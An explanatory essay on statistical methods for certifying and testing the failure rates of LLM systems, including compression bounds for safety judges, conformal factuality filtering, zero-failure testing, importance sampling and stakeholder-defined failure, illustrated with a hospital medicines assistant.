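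Held-out testing avoids this problem. If developers set some examples aside during training, the model doesn't depend on those examples, so b is 0 however large the adaptor is. Suppose they hold out 79 of Egida's 792 examples and a standard adaptor gets 8 of the 79 wrong. The simple formula then limits its error in use to about 24%, well below every Egida certificate in the table. Lamb and colleagues also found that held-out bounds became tighter than their certificates once they reserved about 10% of the two smallest datasets, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. Compression bounds are therefore most useful when labels are so scarce that developers can't spare even a tenth of them. Unlike held-out bounds, they can also help researchers understand why small adaptations generalise.

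The certificates apply only to the conditions under which the researchers collected the sample. Lamb and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer applies after a change to the model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts. An operator would then have to label a new sample and compute a new certificate. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, and those in Egida come from a mixture of ten models. The Egida certificate does not apply to any one of those ten models on its own. A hospital that wanted a judge to monitor its medicines assistant could not use any of these figures and would need labelled answers from that assistant.

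The certificates cover hostile prompts, because Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. But they cover only the attempts in that collection, in the proportions found there, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

A certified limit on average error can also be low even when the judge detects no unsafe answers. If 5% of the assistant's answers are unsafe, a judge that approves every answer is wrong 5% of the time.

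### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction controls errors by changing the system's output. In the version most relevant here, the system splits its answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a cutoff. The user chooses the error rate, α, and labelled cases determine the cutoff.

Suppose a patient asks how to take paracetamol and the assistant's answer contains four claims:

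| Claim | Confidence score | True? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An adult can take 1,000 mg at a time | 0.95 | yes |
| Leave at least four hours between doses | 0.90 | yes |
| You can take six of these doses a day | 0.60 | no |
| You can take it with or without food | 0.40 | yes |

To remove the false claim, the system has to delete everything that scores 0.60 or less. The last claim goes too, although it is true. The procedure finds one cut-off that works for most answers:

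1. Collect n calibration questions that nobody used to build the system, and have the system answer them and score its claims.
2. Ask experts to mark each claim true or false. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, which is 0.60 in the example. If every claim is true, record 0.
3. Sort the n recorded values from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the kth value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
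4. In use, show only claims that score above the cut-off. If there are none, abstain.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the next patient's question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is slightly weaker than being i.i.d. The value for the new answer is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, k is 90, so there is at least a 90% chance that the new value is no higher than the cut-off. When that happens, the system deletes every false claim in the answer.

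The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring method, even random scores, though bad scores make the system delete many true claims. A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration questions, a 99% target at least 99, and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the system can keep the guarantee only by deleting every claim.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 99 questions, the true rate for any one set typically differs from the average by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation). A hospital with an unusually easy set could therefore have a true rate of 85% without knowing it.

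### What the guarantee costs in usefulness

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this method for free-form answers. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand using Google. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained it.

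About 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to 80% while keeping about half of the original claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of answers without false claims from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. The measured rates were close to the targets on average across 1,000 random splits of the data. In individual splits, which had only 25 calibration questions each, the rates varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

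A filter can remove false claims but can't add missing ones. If the assistant writes "you can take 1,000 mg" and then "but not if you have severe liver disease", the filter might delete the second claim and keep the first. Every remaining claim would be true for most adults, but the answer would be more dangerous than before. In an argument, the filter can also leave a true step unsupported by deleting the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning, and notes that Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as factual if each claim, taken on its own, follows from the truth.

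*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards whole answers with high confidence scores and lets it abstain, rather than filtering claims out of a finished answer. In the experiments, this met the target while producing more useful answers than filtering, especially when the claims depended on each other.

### Abstaining until the error is low enough

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims, which makes the guarantee easy to misread. If the assistant receives 1,000 questions, declines 800, and makes a false claim in 50 of the 200 answers it gives, its error rate is 5% across all questions but 25% across the answers that patients see.

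Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore report two extra measures: how often any claims remain after filtering, and how often the non-empty answers are fully correct. They tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives a reference text with each question. At high factuality targets, many answers were empty or said too little to be useful. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims. A small model trained to check whether a text supports a statement did as well as LLM scorers or better, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

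A hospital can also use a simple form of risk control to limit errors among the answers patients see. It first fixes a list of, say, 16 possible cut-offs for the assistant's confidence in a whole answer. For each cut-off, it counts how many calibration questions the assistant would answer and how many of those answers are wrong. It then picks a cut-off at which the upper confidence bound on the error rate is acceptable.

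The compression formula gives the bound, because choosing one of 16 cut-offs takes 4 bits. If the assistant answers 1,000 calibration questions at the chosen cut-off and gets 20 wrong, its measured error rate is 2%. With b = 4, the formula then gives 95% confidence that its error rate on the questions it answers in use is at most 7.4%. If no cut-off gives an acceptable bound, the assistant shouldn't answer at all. The method is useful only if the assistant is usually less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

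### When conditions change after calibration

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which fairly small changes between calibration and use can break. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially for high targets and most of all on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently for other models.

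In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. As they raised the proportion from 10% to 50%, the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. They then added false claims to the calibration answers as well. The filter met its target again only when the calibration set had at least as high a proportion of false claims as the test set, and it then left many more answers empty. To use this repair, an operator must therefore know roughly how many false claims to expect.

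A change of settings can undermine a guarantee even when the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small models and four datasets. It varies the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, and the quantisation, which is how coarsely the computer stores the parameters. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models were under other settings. Providers have good reasons to change both settings. For example, coarser storage makes a model cheaper to run.

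Researchers have also tried to adjust the method for the change, as in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025). The basic idea in this area is to weight the calibration cases. If questions about cold remedies make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of the questions in winter, each should count four times as much, and each of the others two-thirds as much. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the correct answers haven't changed. Like the Ben-David bound, weighting can't help with questions from a children's clinic if the calibration set has none.

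### Average coverage and subgroup coverage

Statisticians call the share of cases in which the conformal guarantee succeeds its coverage. Here, a case is covered if the answer shown to the patient contains no false claim. The guarantee concerns coverage averaged over all patients, so it can hide a badly served group just as an average failure rate can. If 92% of answers are covered for the 95% of patients with healthy livers, but only 52% for the 5% with liver disease, the average is:

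0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The hospital has met its 90% target exactly, although nearly half of the answers to patients with liver disease contain a false claim. This is consistent with the proof. A random set of 99 calibration questions would include about five from these patients, and the answers to those five would have little effect on the cut-off.

The hospital could instead calibrate each group separately, which would give each group its own 90% guarantee but require a lot more data. To collect 99 questions from patients with liver disease by random sampling, it would need about 2,000 questions in total, though it would need fewer if it sought those patients out. The system also needs information about which group a patient belongs to, and many patients won't mention their liver disease. The hospital can't do this for every possible group, because if it divides patients by age,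 illness and every drug they take, most groups will contain one person or nobody.

Compression bounds have the same weakness because they also limit only the average error. A safety judge with a certified error limit of 16.9% could still have a much higher error rate on one kind of harm, such as encouragement of self-harm.

### Who could check the assumptions

Anyone with the necessary training can check the proofs. The assumptions are harder, because different people hold the information needed to check each one:

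| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sample comes from the same distribution as the cases in use | Both | The hospital, once it has records of real questions |
| The model, its instructions and its settings have not changed | Both | The provider |
| Nobody trained the underlying model on the sample | Both | The developer who holds the training data |
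| The description length includes every choice that used the sample | Compression | A reviewer with the adaptor file and the code |
| Nobody adjusted the scoring method using the calibration cases | Conformal | A reviewer with dated records of the work |
| The labels are correct | Both | Experts in the field |

A hospital that rents a model over the internet can't check the second and third assumptions itself. For the second, it needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the model version and settings fixed, or at least to announce every change. It can satisfy the third by using questions that its own patients asked after the model's release, since the developer can't have trained on those.

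To check the first assumption, the hospital can train a classifier to distinguish the sample from recent questions, as for the Ben-David bound. If the classifier succeeds, the questions have changed, but failure doesn't rule out a change, especially not one in the correct answers. The hospital can run this check only on patients' questions that the system has already answered.

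## How much testing a claimed failure rate requires

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run the finished system on new cases and count the failures. A hospital can do this even with a model it rents over the internet, and the test covers the model together with its instructions, filters and retrieval. The number of cases needed depends mainly on how low a failure rate the hospital wants to claim.

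### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the medicines assistant's failure rate and n the number of independent test cases drawn from actual use. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 cases would all pass only about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would all pass less often. If the hospital tests 3,000 cases and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is therefore about 0.1%.

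For other numbers of cases, set the probability of a clean result to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. If an expert needs five minutes to review each answer, the costs are:

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Cases needed, all without a failure | Expert review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
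| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The testing in the last row would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. Even so, the rule makes efficient use of test cases. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2% for 3,000 clean cases, because it doesn't account for counts of rare events varying less than counts of common ones.

The rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method from 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful outputs. The paper bounds the rate from above and below at once, which raises the 3 in the rule to 3.7 at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson method also covers tests in which some cases fail. To support a limit of 0.1%, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases if one fails, 6,300 if two fail, and 10,500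 if five fail.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. The hospital could instead allow up to five failures in 10,500 cases. Passing would support the same claim, and the 0.05% system would pass 57% of the time, but the test would need three and a half times as many cases. The hospital has to choose its plan before it starts, because testers who keep adding cases until the result looks good will accept too many bad systems.

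### Rates too low to test

Some industries require failure rates that no feasible test could confirm. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered aircraft software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need to run those copies for three times as long without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

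Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting how quickly the failure rate fell, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

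Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that debugging has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, which testers can rule out only by running the repaired version for a long time.

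Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. Aircraft controls process about ten inputs a second, which is why they need so many tests. A system with the same requirement that received one input a day, and took a tenth of a second to run on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The medicines assistant is closer to the second case, since a hospital can run many copies at once and its patients ask far fewer than ten questions a second. But testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program. For the assistant, nearly all of the work is the 25,000 hours of review.

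Littlewood and Strigini had calculated how much failure-free testing each claim needs and left readers to judge whether they could do that much. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject the conclusion many later writers drew from these papers, that testing can't support a claim below about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They add that faster computers had made longer tests possible by 2011, which shifted the doubt to other things, such as whether the adjudicator can be trusted. By their reasoning, a hospital that can pay for 2,500 hours of review can support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate. To claim a lower rate than it can pay to test, it needs some other kind of evidence.

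### Weighting failures by how often they occur

The zero-failure rule assumes that test cases arrive in the same proportions as cases in use. The operational profile records those proportions as a probability distribution, and software engineers used such profiles long before LLMs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses one to define the probability of a failure on the next task:

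failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of use that consists of task x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. This definition of F(x) assumes that the software always responds to a task in the same way. For an LLM, F(x) has to be the probability of failure on x, averaged over repeated runs and over the wordings that users choose. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The effect on users depends on how many of them write in the formats that lower accuracy, which the experiment did not measure.

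As on DoseBench, the mix of tasks can decide which of two models does better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions about written passages. BoolQ has yes/no questions, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. Weighting the results by two possible profiles gives:

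| Share of BoolQ / RACE-H | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| 80% / 20% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| 20% / 80% | 62.3% | 83.4% |
| 0% / 100% | 55.2% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o is the better choice only for users whose questions are more than about 93% BoolQ. The larger model did oddly worse on RACE-H, by a wide margin, so these figures are more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a measurement of GPT-4o. The profiles are also invented. In the original experiments, the researchers had no records of real use, so they set the weights by dataset size and then varied them.

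A hospital has the same difficulty before release. It could start from the questions that patients already send to its pharmacists, though people may ask a machine different things. Where the share of each type of question is uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. If a hospital knew only that between 20% and 80% of its questions resembled BoolQ, it could put GPT-4o's accuracy between 62.3% and 83.8%. To narrow that range, it would need better records of use rather than more test cases.

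Rare tasks need to be tested separately. If 1% of questions are about children, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. If the model passes all 3,000, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for questions overall but 9.5% for questions about children. Lowering the second bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 more questions, all about children and all passed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If the failure rate p is constant and the tasks are independent, this probability is again (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of answering all of its next 1,000 questions correctly. A hospital that receives 1,000 questions a day should therefore expect at least one failure on most days, even if the assistant did well in testing.

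The HIP-LLM method also lets assessors include what they believed before the test. In one example, an assessor expects 80–90% of answers to be right and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. The method accepts a range of such beliefs and returns a range of results. This can help when there are few test cases, but a belief worth 100 observations replaces very little of a 3,000-case test.

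### Finding faults and accepting a system

Testers usually have one of two purposes. In fault-finding, which Zhao calls debug testing, they choose hard or suspicious cases to make the system fail so that developers can repair it. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether its failure rate is low enough. Zhao compares the two kinds of tester to a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and a driving examiner, who takes the learner along an ordinary route.

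The number of faults that testers find is a poor guide to the failure rate. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, developers could fix a model's failures on a hundred strange prompts found by a red team without making a difference that any patient would notice.

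Some rare faults are worth repairing because they could kill someone. Attackers also look for rare faults, so how often ordinary patients enter a prompt is a poor guide to how often an attacker will use it. For these reasons, Zhao treats safety and security as separate claims that a low failure rate cannot establish.

Many benchmarks are better suited to finding faults than to estimating failure rates. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. It includes only prompts that at least one model in a panel of leading models got wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a model's error rate on these prompts is a poor guide to its error rate on everyday questions, even very easy ones.

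An acceptance test needs to set a limit on the upper confidence bound for the failure rate, not just on the measured rate. In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a customer-support system only if the bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the system. Thirteen failures in about 710 independent conversations would produce these figures. With 25 failures in 1,400 conversations, the measured rate would still be 1.8%, but the bound would be just below 2.5%. The first result doesn't prove that the system is bad, and the company can reasonably plan a larger test.

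### Related cases carry less information

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but several questions from one patient are not. If the assistant answers one correctly, it will probably answer the others correctly too. An outdated drug label in the retrieval database, or a service fault one afternoon, can also affect several cases at once. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, and that confidence intervals calculated as if the responses were independent will be too narrow.

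A standard formula gives the approximate loss for groups of equal size:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four similar prompts. For the twelve best models, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the 544 prompts gave about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. The loss is fairly small because failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its close variants.

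The loss grows quickly with the size of the groups. If 300 patients ask ten questions each and ρ is 0.2, their 3,000 questions are worth about 1,070 independent ones. A clean result supports a limit of roughly 0.28%, nearly three times the limit the zero-failure rule gives for 3,000 independent cases. The hospital can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every case came out the same. The cautious choice is to count patients instead of questions, which gives a limit of 1%. If it can, the hospital should test one question each from 3,000 patients, spread over several weeks.

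Ten messages in one conversation are also not ten independent tests, because a wrong answer early on can lead to more wrong answers later. In Zhao's example, each billing dispute counts as one case, which starts with the customer's first message and ends when the customer gets an answer, staff take over, or the conversation reaches a set length.

### Concentrating tests where failures are likely

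The zero-failure rule takes cases as they come. Testers who know where failures are likely can use fewer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers. They wrote nine templates and filled the blanks in about 100,000 ways for each. The models rarely failed, but their failures clustered on a few values:

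| Model | Value in the problem | Share of the model's failures on that template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | sugar and water in a ratio of some number to 1 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on low reasoning effort | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | an area of 35 | 81% |

The causes were often simple. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, converted a cup of water into 16 teaspoons although the problem didn't call for any conversion.

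Importance sampling uses such clusters by testing the difficult values more often and then correcting for the extra tests. Suppose a blank has 100 equally likely values, and the model fails on half of the problems with one of those values and on none of the others. Its failure rate is 0.5%, so 1,000 ordinary tests would produce about five failures, which is too few for a precise estimate. If half of the tests used the difficult value, there would be about 250 failures. That value would be 50 times as common as in ordinary tests, so each failure would count as one fiftieth. The estimate would be 250 ÷ 50 = 5 failures in 1,000, which is the right rate with far less random variation.

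Testers don't know the difficult values in advance, so Kim and colleagues search for them:

1. Fill the blanks at random and record which problems the model gets wrong.
2. Make the values in those problems more likely in the next round.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Mix in some of the original random sampling, so that every problem can still appear.
5. Estimate the failure rate, giving each failure the weight that corrects for how often testers chose its values.

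At best, the method reduced the number of test problems needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. This was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, taking the most common of 16 answers as the model's answer. With the most common of four answers, the method made almost no difference on the same template. The next-largest reduction for any model and template was about 17-fold, and many were between two- and fivefold. Voting over more answers removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes repeatedly, which are easier to target. Failure rates measured with voting therefore don't apply to a patient who receives a single answer.

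The estimates were precise enough to separate models that look equally good on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, with voting over 16 answers, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, 2.4 times as many. A test of 3,000 ordinary cases could easily miss this difference, because each model would probably fail on at most two.

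This method requires testers to know every possible input, its probability and its correct answer. For a mathematics template, a program can supply all three, so Kim and colleagues could evaluate up to a million sampled problems without an expert reading any of them. In clinical conversation, nobody can list all the ways patients will describe a symptom or say how likely each one is, and an expert has to judge nearly every answer.

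A hospital can still use the method for narrow parts of the work. It could write a template such as "I took [dose] mg of [product] [number] hours ago. Can I take more?" and have a program apply the label's limits. The estimate would hold only for questions in that form, but the search might reveal a product or dose that the assistant repeatedly gets wrong.

For free-text questions, it can use a simpler version based on groups it already knows to be risky. If 5% of questions mention liver disease, it could take half of its test cases from that group. Each of these would count as 0.1 of a case in the overall estimate, and each of the others as 1.9. The experts would spend half their time on the patients most likely to come to harm, but the estimate for everyone else would be less precise.

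### Running the same question many times

Most benchmarks run each prompt once or a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran a fixed set of safety prompts 100 times each. About 5.5% of the responses failed at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 7.6% failed at temperature 1. In a second experiment, Broadwater compared four models on about 225 prompts. Their failure rates looked similar with up to three runs per prompt, but more runs revealed substantial differences.

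Two models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. A rate of 5.5% could mean that a model always fails on one prompt in 18, or that it fails on every prompt about once in 18 runs. Running each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two. But a hospital that can review 3,000 answers will estimate the model's overall failure rate better with one answer to each of 3,000 questions than with 100 answers to each of 30. Repetition is more useful for a short list of questions on which any failure would be serious, such as those about overdoses.

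Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly, four times each. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but managed all 16 for an average of only 85.8% of families. Small differences in ordinary accuracy became large ones:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
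| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Any model's score falls when it has to be right 16 times in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all the runs, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. A hospital could catch some of the intermittent errors by having the assistant answer twice and comparing the answers, but this would not help with the consistent errors, which affect every patient who asks the question.

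Some harmful outputs are so rare that repeated runs will probably never produce them. Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. When no sampled response is harmful, the Clopper-Pearson interval for this probability has a lower limit of zero, so it can't show that the model is capable of harm. They instead search the possible responses, guided by signals inside the model, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability must be at least this sum, because any harmful responses they missed could only increase it. Unlike a confidence bound, this lower bound can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, though it does depend on judging correctly which responses are harmful.

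Such a lower bound can justify rejecting a system. If the search finds harmful responses with a total probability of one in a million, and users send the prompt ten million times a year, they will receive at least ten harmful responses a year on average. The bound can't justify accepting a system, because a search that finds no harmful responses may have missed them.

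## Who decides what counts as a failure

Every failure rate depends on how failure is defined and on the adjudicator, the person, panel or program that decides whether an output failed. In 2023, Hung and colleagues found that a score can be misleading when the adjudicator checks for the wrong thing. They used two automated tools to score the safety of five models' answers on medical and legal tasks, and every average score was above 0.94 out of 1. When they read ten randomly chosen answers to patients' questions and ten to legal questions, they found problems in eight of the medical answers and three of the legal ones.

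The safety tools mainly recognise toxic speech, so they had trouble with flawed answers that weren't offensive. One medical answer contained the words "Based on the pictures you have provided", although the model couldn't process images. Another advised cleaning a dog bite when the reference answer called for an injection. A legal answer told the user that a website may not need explicit consent for cookies, without explaining when that would be true. The tools for measuring factual accuracy had similar trouble. One of them gave a score of 0.946 to the answer "(Yes, No, Maybe)", which only repeated part of the question.

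With only ten answers per task, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problematic answers runs from 44% to 97% for the medical task and from 7% to 65% for the legal one. All 20 answers came from two versions of GPT4ALL-MPT, a small model long out of date, and the researchers judged them without help from doctors or lawyers. Nobody can infer from this how often current LLMs fail. The experiment is better evidence about the tools, because a better model doesn't make a toxicity detector any better at recognising bad medical advice.

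### What stakeholders can add

Hung and colleagues recommended that developers design safety checks with domain experts and with stakeholders (the people who use a system or are affected by it). Stakeholders can contribute things that a test set can't.

Suppose a hospital is developing a tool that drafts discharge summaries, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what to do next. The developers compare each draft with the patient's record and count it as a failure if it contains a false statement. They then show some drafts to patients, nurses, doctors and an interpreter.

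The patients notice that a draft can be entirely true and still not tell them whom to call if a wound turns red. The developers' definition of failure misses this harm because it covers only false statements, so they add important omissions to it.

The nurses and doctors then rate how severe each kind of failure is, which changes the developers' view of two versions of the tool. The invented figures below are failures per 1,000 summaries:

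| Failure | Severity | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong ward name | minor | 30 | 4 |
| Follow-up appointment missing | moderate | 9 | 2 |
| Blood thinner missing from the list of medicines | severe | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 40 | 12 |

Version B fails less than a third as often as version A overall, but it leaves out the blood thinner six times as often, so most hospitals would prefer version A.

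The nurses also know which cases the tool will be used on. On Friday afternoons, many patients go home soon after a doctor has changed their medicines, before anyone has updated the record. The interpreter adds that one patient in five reads the summary in translation or with a relative's help. The test set contains neither situation, so the developers have to add both to the operational profile.

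The doctors suggest using their own summaries as the benchmark for an acceptable failure rate. If they leave out a blood thinner four times in 1,000, version A does better and version B does worse. The patients may still want a lower limit, since one fault in the tool could affect every ward at once. Measuring the doctors' failure rate can help with this decision but doesn't determine how much risk patients should accept.

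Finally, the interpreter finds a hazard that nobody else had considered. The tool writes "take once a day", and "once" is Spanish for eleven. A Spanish speaker who reads little English could take eleven tablets.

The people who judge a model's outputs may have different needs from the people who use them. For example, a doctor who reads a discharge summary in ten seconds is a poor judge of whether a patient can follow it. Zhao therefore recommends specifying both which users an assessment covers and who judges the outputs.

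### The UK Commission's engagement research

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. According to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. The main exercises were:

| Exercise | Participants |
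| --- | --- |
| Health Foundation surveys, 2025 | 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff |
| Ipsos survey, December 2025 | 2,214 adults |
| Online call for evidence, December 2025 to February 2026 | 761 responses |
| Focus groups with healthcare professionals, February and March 2026 | 117 people from 31 organisations |
| Online workshops with groups that such research often misses, March 2026 | 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability |
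| Deliberative workshops, March and April 2026 | 78 members of the public |

Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports on the deliberative workshops, where participants heard from experts, discussed real uses of AI and weighed competing aims such as accuracy, speed and equity. Participants put accuracy first and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They wanted speed pursued only once accuracy and human oversight were assured, but accepted lighter rules for low-risk uses such as administration. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most participants supported AI in healthcare provided there were strong safeguards.

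Many respondents to the December survey set a stricter standard, wanting AI to be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, and a minority believed that it would never be safe enough. A tool that is only as safe as an average doctor would not meet the first group's standard.

The smaller groups added other kinds of failure. A consistent theme in National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* was that patients should be able to speak to a professional when they need to. Workshop participants also regarded exclusion as a risk to patient safety. By that standard, a booking system fails a patient who can't use it, even if all its answers are correct. The healthcare professionals were sceptical of accuracy figures from controlled settings and wanted evidence from real clinics, including from patients with complicated conditions.

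NHS staff, industry and the public gave very different answers. In a survey by the Health Foundation, 80% of NHS staff supported using AI for patient care, compared with 54% of the public. In the call for evidence, 77% of patients and members of the public thought current regulation too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. A hospital that consulted only its staff or its suppliers would probably set a more permissive limit than its patients would.

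These exercises covered healthcare AI in general, including tools that read scans. A hospital can't learn from them how severe a missing follow-up appointment is, so it still has to ask its own patients and staff about its own tool.

### Whether involvement changes the result

Very few studies measure whether involving users or affected people changes a system or improves its results. Most research records what people think. A direct test would be fairly simple. Two teams could each define failure for the same discharge-summary tool, one of them working with patients, nurses and an interpreter. Researchers could then compare how many of the first year's problems each definition covered.

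The Commission says in its press release that its recommendations respond directly to the public's views. They include telling patients when AI plays a part in their care, monitoring systems for as long as they are in use, and authorising new models in stages. These recommendations do match the public's views, but that doesn't prove the public influenced them. Professionals and companies also asked for continuous monitoring, so the Commission might have recommended it without hearing from the public.

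There is some evidence that clinicians influence how researchers test systems. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, drew up a list of the errors LLMs make in medicine and revised its categories after a panel of clinicians reviewed it. They didn't measure whether the revised list was better than the original.

Participants can help find hazards even if they are unrepresentative. One interpreter is enough to discover the problem with "once", even if she is not typical of the hospital's patients. Critics of participation argue that people with strong views are more likely to answer a call for evidence, and that six people can't speak for everyone with a learning disability. This objection is much more serious when the aim is to estimate how many people hold a view, which takes a random sample such as the one Ipsos used.

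Group size still matters for finding hazards. If one person in ten would notice a particular problem, a group of 26 has a 94% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of six has a 47% chance. The MHRA commissioned the separate workshops because ordinary deliberation may leave some groups out, which partly answers the criticism.

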